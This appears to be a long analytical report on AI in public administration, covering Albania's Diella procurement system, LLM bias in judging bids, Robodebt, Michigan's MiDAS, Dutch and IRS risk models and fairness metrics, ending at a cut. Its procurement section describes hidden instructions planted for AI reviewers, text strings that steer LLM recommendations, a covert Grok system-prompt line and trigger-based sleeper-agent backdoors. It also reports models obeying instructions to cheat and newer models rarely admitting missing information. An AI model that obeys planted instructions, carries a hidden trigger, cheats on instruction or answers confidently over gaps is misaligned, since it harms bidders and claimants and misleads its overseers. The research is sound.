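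In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors put the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, under house arrest. They allege that senior officials there rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors have charged both officials and two owners of technology companies, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted, and a court may yet clear them.

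OCCRP reported that the contract to develop Diella wasn't among the suspect tenders, and El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* found no sign that anyone had used the system to commit irregularities. A widely repeated story about an AI minister that stole money came from a Croatian satirical website, according to the Russian news site Holod. The speaker of Russia's parliament had told it as fact at a meeting Vladimir Putin attended.

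A machine that scored bids could not have detected most of the alleged methods. According to IntelliNews, the kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The machine would have recorded any withdrawal without the threats that led to it.

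A year after the appointment, Diella still had no clear role in procurement, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded in September 2026, according to El País Uruguay. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been finished. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. Nobody has reported a tender that the AI decided, so Albania doesn't yet provide evidence on whether AI prevents corruption in tenders.

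The legal position is also unsettled. A decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. It is less clear who would answer for a particular award, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Alba Brojka's policy brief for the European Movement in Albania, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026), similarly argues that the country's ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needs.

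Albeu.com's *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. He said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. Earlier that month, according to 24 ore's *Rama*, he had spoken of procurement carried out entirely through AI, but the government says that people would make the decisions under the new plan.

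*Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the Media and Information Agency, describes a much larger role for AI than scoring bids. Diella is to oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of offers. If this works, it could catch a specification tailored to one bidder, which a system that only scored bids would miss. Diella would also assemble each company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect them. Rama said work on building the system was only about to begin. The economy minister hopes to have AI in procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

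### Looking for rigged tenders

An AI system can also help investigators decide which tenders to examine, without awarding anything itself. The simplest tools count red flags, such as a very short deadline, a late change to the criteria or a single bidder. Researchers often treat a single bid as a sign of risk because a specification tailored to one company tends to drive others away.

Albania does well on this measure. According to figures that Rama gave in his November speech, only 23 percent of its contracts had a single bidder in 2025, against 32.3 percent in the European Union. That is encouraging, but the measure misses favouritism in tenders with more than one bidder. A favoured company can ask a friend to submit a losing bid, which makes a suspicious tender look normal, and a real competitor can be threatened, as allegedly happened to the entrepreneur in the AKSHI case.

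Combining records can reveal more than checking each one alone. Tirana Times reported that companies that won AKSHI contracts tended to have very high profits relative to their revenue. A program that compared tender results with company accounts could have flagged these firms years earlier. High profits can have honest causes, especially in software, so a flag would only have been a reason to investigate.

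Statistical tools can also examine the bids themselves for signs of collusion. When companies secretly agree who will win, the others submit high bids for show, and these often lie closer together than honest bids would. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, trained models on such patterns in Swiss construction tenders, using cases in which investigators already knew whether a cartel had rigged the bids. The models correctly classified more than 80 percent of tenders not used in training.

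Whether that is good enough depends on how common rigging is, as with the search for wasteful contracts. If a tool is right 80 percent of the time for both rigged and honest tenders, and 5 percent of tenders are rigged, then out of 1,000 tenders it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190. Only about 17 percent of the flagged tenders would be rigged. An investigator could use that list to choose which files to open, but a ministry that cancelled every flagged tender would mostly punish honest bidders. These screens also look for collusion between companies, so they may well miss an official who helps a single company.

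The best evidence on corruption by officials again comes from Brazil. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model to predict from a town's budget whether auditors would find corruption there. They calculated that using the model's predictions to choose which towns to audit would uncover almost twice as many corrupt towns as auditing the same number at random.

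Brazil was unusually suitable for this because a lottery had decided which towns the auditors visited. Most countries know only about the corruption that police or journalists pursued, and a model trained on those cases learns where investigators tend to look. If they never examined the president's home region, the model may rate it as clean. The Brazilian result also comes from a simulation using past budgets, and mayors who knew how the model worked could move suspicious spending under other headings. A government would therefore need to keep some random audits to check whether the predictions still held.

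It is better to catch a rigged tender before the contract is awarded, because nobody then has to cancel the contract and pay compensation. Brazil's federal auditors use a tool called Alice that scans new tender notices and alerts them to possible irregularities. Bulgaria's planned SIGMA system would do similar work and publish its advice.

### The favourites of a language model

An LLM that marks bids has no relatives to favour, but it may favour text written by an LLM. In *AI–AI bias*, a study in the journal PNAS, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same kind of item (consumer products, scientific papers or films), one written by a person and one by an LLM. The models tended to choose the item an LLM had described. For products, GPT-4 preferred the LLM's text about nine times in ten, while human testers preferred it only a little more than a third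 of the time. There were just 13 human testers, and the models are now old, but the gap is so wide that better writing probably doesn't explain it.

A similar bias appears in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred CVs they had written to those written by people or other models, even after controlling for quality. In simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Simple changes that made it harder for the model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

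Neither study tested public tenders, though the mechanism should carry over to any bid that consists largely of prose. In the invented school-meals tender, a cook who writes her own proposal could lose the seven points that decide the contract to a rival with a subscription to the right model. A government could reduce the problem by asking for facts in fixed fields, such as the number of kitchens and past hygiene ratings, and giving few marks for prose. It could also test for the bias cheaply by having an LLM rewrite old bids without changing their content, then comparing the marks. (Whether a model also favours people by race, sex or origin needs tests of its own.)

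Companies can go further and write bids to exploit the AI system. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a "model" that gave the same carefully designed answer to every question. An LLM judge preferred that answer to a real model's answers 86.5 percent of the time, after an adjustment for length. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) added a string of text to the page of an invented coffee machine, which made an LLM much more likely to recommend that product first.

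In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 scientific papers by researchers at 14 institutions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to give only praise. A bidder with millions at stake has a stronger motive to try this than an academic. Software can easily remove white text, but persuasive wording that looks normal to a person is harder to remove. Nobody knows how often such tricks would work against a current model in a real tender.

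The most serious favouritism would come from whoever controls the system. An LLM follows written instructions that bidders don't usually see, and a sentence such as "give weight to experience with this ministry" would help existing suppliers in every tender. In February 2025, for example, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

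Someone has to find such a line before it can be removed, and a preference trained into the model would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Someone could in principle train a model to favour any bid containing a certain phrase, and an inspector who tested it with ordinary bids would see nothing unusual.

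Nobody has shown that a government's procurement system contains a preference of this kind, but each part of the mechanism has worked in experiments. In a dice game run by Köbis and colleagues, LLMs obeyed instructions to cheat more readily than people did. Holod reports that after the arrests in Albania, Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up to let doubtful contracts through.

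A corrupt panel member can usually influence only the tenders his panel judges, and he needs his colleagues to cooperate or ignore what he is doing. Someone who can edit a national AI system's instructions doesn't need colleagues to do either, and can favour a friend in every tender in the country by adding one sentence.

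## Deciding individual claims and debts

Most people who wrongly lose a benefit can't afford a lawyer, while a company that wrongly loses a government contract usually can. There are also far more of these people than companies. Benefit decisions are among the most tempting to automate, because a welfare agency applies the same written rules to recorded facts millions of times a year.

### One claim through an automated office

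Suppose a woman claims unemployment benefit after losing her job in a café, and the agency later checks whether it paid her the right amount. A program first matches her benefit record with her tax record. If the tax office lists the café under its owner's company name, the program may count one job as two. A rule then calculates what she should have received, or a predictive model estimates how likely she is to have cheated. The rule may misstate the law, and the model may have been trained on past cases that officials got wrong.

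The program records any difference as a debt and sends a notice, perhaps to an old address. If she doesn't answer, the agency deducts money from her current benefit, takes her tax refund or hires a debt collector. Nobody has much reason to recheck the café's name until she appeals.

Errors grow along this path because each step treats the previous step's result as fact. In an example with invented numbers, a program finds 10,000 discrepancies, and 6,000 of them have innocent explanations. Of those 6,000 people, 40 percent reply and clear the matter up. The program bills the other 3,600, who owe nothing. If one in ten of them appeals and wins, the agency corrects 360 debts and collects 3,240 false ones. An agency that measured its errors by successful appeals would count only 360 of the 3,600 false debts.

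A wrong line of code harms everyone with the same kind of payslip, while a caseworker who misreads a payslip harms one person. But because the code repeats the same error, the agency can find every case it affected once somebody notices it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at nearly every step. It began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016 and ran until November 2019. After a change of government, it was investigated by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

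The welfare agency had compared benefit records with tax records for years. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken the officers about 43 years at their old pace. The government expected the package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme (all Robodebt amounts are in Australian dollars). To save that much, it had to process most cases without an officer.

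Recipients now received a letter with the income their employer had reported to the tax office, and had to go online to explain any difference. If they didn't respond or couldn't explain it, the program divided the income evenly across the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned that amount. The program did the same for people who logged on and confirmed the employer's figure, which was often correct as a yearly total. Nobody had warned them how the agency would use it.

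Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that someone who lost their job in July could get help in July. The commission's expert on averaging wrote in Austaxpolicy that the method suited people with stable earnings all year. Many recipients don't work standard hours, and the method works especially badly for students because the Australian tax year starts in the middle of the academic year.

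### A false debt of $5,525

A simplified example with invented figures shows what averaging did. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other half. He earns nothing while on benefit and reports this truthfully. Under the rules, his benefit for a fortnight falls by half of any income above $150.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
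|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct deduction per fortnight | no benefit paid | $0 |
| Deduction after averaging | no benefit paid | $425 |

He earned $26,000, which averages $1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The program subtracts the disregarded $150 and halves the remaining $850, so it calculates an overpayment of $425 for each fortnight he was on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a false debt of $5,525.

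Robodebt also added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,077.50. The commission found that the program sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice. For this man, that would raise the averaged income to $2,000 and the false debt to $12,025, or to his whole benefit if that was less. If his employer had reported the exact dates he worked, averaging over those dates would have produced no debt, but employers only had to state the financial year.

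Averaging was unfair to people who hadn't been overpaid, and it could also miss real debts. Someone who stayed on benefit all year and secretly earned $300 every second fortnight would owe $975. Their average income would be $150 a fortnight, which the rules disregard, so the program would find nothing to recover.

### When silence counts as proof

The averaging formula did the most harm when people didn't reply, and the agency had good reason to expect that many wouldn't. Only about 40 percent of people responded in the 2015 pilots. At that rate, the program would have applied averaging to about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases because the person hadn't replied.

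Many recipients had moved, or no longer checked an online account they had last used years before. The agency wanted payslips up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people online. The agency hadn't tested the screens with users before the national launch.

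A reply rate of 40 percent would have been harmless under the old system because an officer who heard nothing could still ask the employer. Robodebt instead used the least reliable method for the people on whom it had the least information. Each person who gave up also added to the apparent savings.

Better software wouldn't have fixed the legal problem. In late 2014 lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way the agency assessed income wouldn't change.

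According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the welfare agency, had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they prepared that submission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) also found that in 2017 a second official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, partly because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions the two had made to it. The separate commission that investigated the scheme described public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and neither Withnell nor Wilson had a relative to favour.

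### What Robodebt cost

The government raised an estimated $1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. About 381,000 of them paid back almost $752 million. Other counts differ. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, for example, gives 526,000 as the number of people asked to repay money they didn't owe.

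AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reported the inquiry's findings that the scheme saved $406 million, instead of the planned $4.7 billion, and cost $971 million. The government therefore lost $565 million, not counting the latest compensation. The planned figure probably includes later extensions of the scheme.

In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later refunded or cancelled the debts. In June 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement of $112 million, including legal costs, to compensate people for interest on their money. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the government also agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

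The recipients' lawyers appealed in 2024 for more compensation, which led to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court approved it on 23 June 2026. It includes $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payment scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028. Correcting mass errors costs so much in large part because a person has to review each file to work out how the debt affected someone, even though the program could calculate that debt from ten-year-old earnings in moments.

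### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. De Liban and Marwick (2024), in *AI Can’t Solve Government Waste*, put the number of people falsely accused at nearly 40,000.

One of MiDAS's faults closely resembled Robodebt's. The system could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden their wages. It then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant no longer used, and the system could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and the state collected it by seizing wages and tax refunds.

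A mismatch between two records may show that an amount is wrong, but not that anyone lied. An investigator would need to know what the claimant understood when filling in the form, and MiDAS had no evidence of that. The state reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong. The process imposed penalties based on its findings instead of giving investigators a list of cases to check.

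The courts treated this mainly as a failure of due process, the right to fair notice and a chance to answer before the state takes something away. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* that claimants could sue agency officials on that ground. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

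### Arkansas's home care

In Arkansas the software set the amount of help that disabled people received at home. Nurses had previously used their judgement to decide how many hours of care each person needed. From 2016 the state entered the answers to a long assessment into an algorithm, which sorted people into groups with a fixed number of hours. De Liban and Marwick write that thousands of disabled adults faced drastic cuts to care that kept them out of nursing homes. (De Liban represented some of them in court, so he isn't a neutral witness, though the cuts themselves aren't in dispute.)

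Some of the cuts followed from the design, because the groups allowed fewer hours than the nurses had. Others were mistakes. The software didn't account properly for cerebral palsy, so hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A nurse visiting someone with cerebral palsy would probably have noticed the condition. The people affected couldn't have found the mistake from their letters, and the litigation revealed it.

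The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method in 2017. The following year, a state judge struck down the rule that introduced it because the department hadn't given the public adequate notice. The judge therefore didn't have to decide how accurate an algorithm must be. The rule would have been invalid even if the algorithm had been programmed correctly, and proper notice might not have prevented the error about cerebral palsy.

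### What this implies for language models

The Michigan and Arkansas systems, which De Liban and Marwick describe as part of AI's "disastrous track record" in government, mostly applied fixed rules that people had written. Robodebt used simple division. None of the three therefore shows that an LLM would misread a claim. An LLM could plausibly have done better in some respects. For example, it could have read a man's letter explaining that he lost his job in December, noticed that the yearly total was therefore misleading, and asked for his last payslip.

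Changing the software would not fix the faults outside the calculation. An agency that used an LLM could still send notices to old addresses, treat silence as guilt, leave out the telephone number and tell Cabinet that nothing had changed. Clear, confident letters written by an LLM might even make a false debt more convincing.

LLMs also make errors that are harder to predict than those of the older systems. Averaging was wrong in the same way every time, and anyone with the formula and a calculator could show it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Publication would probably have exposed the flaw in averaging within a week. But an expert given an LLM's instructions, or even the whole model, couldn't tell in advance which claims it would get wrong.

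Small reading errors also add up. If a claim depends on n facts and a model reads each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets at least one wrong with probability 1 − pⁿ. With five facts and 98 percent accuracy on each, it would misread at least one fact in about 10 percent of claims. An agency that tested the model only on single questions would see a 2 percent error rate and could badly underestimate how many claims contain an error.

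### Tests on tax rules and government work

In 2025, the tax-software company Column Tax used a benchmark called TaxCalcBench to test whether leading models could calculate entire tax returns. The returns were simplified US federal ones, and the models had all the information they needed, but even the best got fewer than a third right. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and wrongly decided who was eligible for credits. Newer models would very likely score higher, and any model can avoid most of the arithmetic mistakes by passing the figures to ordinary tax software. For benefits, eligibility mistakes matter more than arithmetic ones, because software that does the calculation can't correct a wrong answer about whether a child lives with the claimant.

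*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), a study by the City of Amsterdam and two universities, reports a different weakness. The study tested more than 30 models in Dutch for possible government use. Officials on the project's advisory board had said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. The researchers therefore wrote a separate test of 530 prompts that a model couldn't or shouldn't simply answer, for example because they contained a false premise or left out necessary information.

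OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy, at 0.76, but lowest for honesty, acknowledging the problem in only 14 percent of the prompts. The older GPT-4o acknowledged it in 43 percent, and a small model from the French company Mistral in 41 percent. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to seem helpful, and that such training rewards confident answers.

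This is the wrong combination for a benefits office, where files are often incomplete. Robodebt used an average to fill a gap in its records, and a model that rarely flags missing information might fill a gap with a plausible guess. The test doesn't show how often that would happen, because its prompts were designed to be unanswerable and none of the tests covered benefit or tax law. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it to a minimum, which may have hurt GPT-5 especially. Other LLMs graded the honesty answers, after a check against human judgements. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's leading model. An agency could run a better test by taking old claims with known answers, deleting one document from each and counting how often the model's output requests it.

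Until such tests exist, it is safer to have an LLM propose the facts from the documents, have the claimant confirm them, and use a published rule to calculate the amount. If the LLM misreads a document, the claimant can then recognise the wrong date or wage. This wouldn't help a claimant who never sees the notice, so if a claimant doesn't reply, the case would have to go to an official instead of automatically becoming a debt.

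### How often people get it wrong

Automation should be compared with the caseworkers it would replace, who make many mistakes. The United States has unusually good figures on errors in its food assistance programme, SNAP, because states re-examine a random sample of cases and federal officials check part of that work. In the 2024 fiscal year the payment error rate was 10.9 percent, with overpayments making up about 9.3 percent of the money and underpayments about 1.7 percent.

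These errors include claimants' mistakes as well as caseworkers', and staff already use software for the calculations. The rate measures money, not the share of people who got a wrong decision. Even so, given this rate, it seems unreasonable to demand perfect software. A system that cut the rate to 5 percent would be an improvement if its errors were no more harmful and no harder to correct than the current ones. MiDAS would clearly fail that test, though a well-made program that only checked caseworkers' sums might pass.

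Software alone has done little to improve decisions on individual claims and debts. De Liban and Marwick report that a system in Rhode Island left the state largely unable to provide food assistance to people who qualified for it.

Error rates also leave out people who qualify but never apply. Automation has a much better record with this group. Since 2015 Austria's tax offices have used details from the civil register to pay the family allowance after a birth without waiting for an application. Since 2019 Estonia has offered parents their family benefits once they register a child, and they only need to confirm the offer online. In both countries the government already holds the facts it needs, such as the child's birth, and few of them are open to dispute.

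The United States did something similar on a much larger scale in 2020, when it sent about 160 million pandemic payments, mostly without an application. It used tax and benefit records to decide who qualified. GAO found that almost 1.1 million payments, less than 1 percent of the total but worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to people who had died. A check against death records would have stopped many of them. More troublingly, the automatic system worked least well for some of the people who most needed the money, because those too poor to file a tax return often had to register before they could be paid.

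Most of these errors cost the government money, whereas Robodebt's errors took money from people who had little. The programs also handled missing information differently. When Austria's registers lack something needed for the family allowance, the tax office writes to the parents to ask for it.

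## Testing decisions for prejudice

A benefits office can make few mistakes overall and still make most of them about the same group of people, which an average error rate doesn't show. To find out whether its software treats groups equally, an agency has to count the errors for each group separately and then decide which differences matter.

### How software without feelings can discriminate

A predictive model trained on a city's old welfare investigations will learn where investigators tended to look, as with corruption audits. It may therefore score immigrant families as risky because the city used to check them more thoroughly. Deleting nationality from the records may not help if other details indicate it. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a Rotterdam algorithm that ranked welfare recipients by features such as their clothing and their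 fluency in Dutch, which is closely linked to a migrant background.

People whose records have more gaps will also fail more checks, however honest they are. A fixed rule can work better for some people than for others, as Robodebt's income averaging did for people with steady jobs. And the city may have set the model to flag a mistake that one group makes more often and to ignore costlier mistakes by everyone else.

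Officials can also put the group into the model directly.

### The Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it.

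Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and asked them for more evidence, but often refused to say what was missing. The official handling the file couldn't see what had produced the model's score. Even a missing signature on a childcare contract could lead to a demand to repay a large sum at once. The fraud team had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave it a reason to keep the money even when the accusation was wrong.

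Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The trade magazine Computable explained that a parent's right to the benefit depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, whatever their nationality. To check for lawful residence, officials could have used residence status itself. The citizenship question instead raised the score of a German engineer who was entitled to the benefit. The government apologised in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament.

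Amnesty International blames the scandal on harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings, as well as on the model. Without the citizenship question, the tax authority would have selected some different families and treated them just as badly.

### A target that singled out Black taxpayers

Removing information such as race from the data doesn't always prevent unequal treatment. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no record of taxpayers' race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

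"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. Because the returns don't show race, the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. They tested the assumptions behind both methods on about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race appears in North Carolina's voter records.

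Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers that is larger for those with children. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants. Software chooses most of the audited returns without human review. The IRS audited Black claimants more often even when Elzayn and colleagues compared them with other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

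To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. These audits revealed errors in returns that the usual software might never have selected, so the researchers could simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Each row of the table assumes that about 1.45 percent of EITC claimants are audited.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
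|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual unpaid tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, but public documents describe its main EITC programme as a search for people who aren't eligible for credits. The simulation that targets ineligible claimants produces audit rates close to the real ones. Eligibility depends largely on children, and Black claimants more often claimed a child they weren't entitled to. This may partly reflect family patterns, because someone helping to raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor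 enough for the credit. Those people were disproportionately not Black.

Uneven data probably added to the gap. When the simulation used predicted overclaims instead of true ones, the difference between the groups grew from about 1.1 to 1.75 percentage points. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and these records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

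Changing the target would not produce equal audit rates. If the IRS chose returns by predicted unpaid tax, it would audit non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. It could defend that difference by the money owed, but someone would still have to decide whether that justifies it.

The present target also costs less. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return includes substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the new target would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3 to 93 percent, bringing the average cost from about $33 to $345. But the average return selected by prediction would contain about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, and collecting even a tenth of that would cover the added cost.

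The IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It then cut the number of EITC audits and began developing two new machine-learning models to choose returns. However, the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS hadn't set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. With fewer audits, fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates could stay the same.

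### Amsterdam chooses a measure

Amsterdam's officials knew about the Dutch scandals while developing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. They wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those they investigated, and avoid bias. Anyone the model flagged could be asked for bank statements or receive an unannounced home visit.

The city followed most of the standard advice. It consulted outside experts, left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcode. It chose a type of model that shows how each of its 15 inputs affects the score. It also gave journalists the code and ran tests for them on data it couldn't legally release. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates still wanted the project stopped, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

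Amsterdam had to define bias before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four possible measures, with figures for the first version of the model. A flag is "wrong" here if the application didn't need investigation.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
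| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so Dutch applicants could also complain of unfair treatment. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Someone who thought a flag should be equally likely to be wrong for everyone would have chosen the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision.

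### Why no score can pass every test

A dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, made this conflict well known. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's figures were correct.

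In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that the conflict is general, using three conditions. A score of 30 percent should mean a 30 percent chance of the outcome in every group. The average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who don't. No score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group.

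Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no flags with one line of algebra:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a fraud model, p is the share of a group that committed fraud. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who committed fraud. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of frauds the model misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest people it flags. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ.

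As an invented example, suppose a model flags possible fraud in two groups of 1,000 people each. In each group, half of its flags are correct and it misses 40 percent of the frauds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 60 | 120 |
| Honest people flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Honest people in total | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

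An honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group A, although the model's flags are right equally often in both groups. The agency could lower the share of honest people flagged in group B to 6.7 percent, or about 53 people. If it still caught 120 frauds in group B, about 69 percent of the flags there would be right, against 50 percent in group A, so officials would have reason to treat a flag differently depending on the group. If it kept the share of correct flags at 50 percent, it would catch only 53 of group B's 200 frauds. A more accurate model would reduce the conflict between equally reliable flags and equal rates of wrongful flags, but would not remove it.

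The formula also takes the fraud rates as given, though they are often the most doubtful figures. The table for Smart Check implies that investigators judged the applications of about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others to need investigation. The difference could come from real errors in the applications, from the way the city had chosen whom to investigate, or from stricter treatment of foreigners. The formula can't distinguish between these causes.

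### Correcting Smart Check

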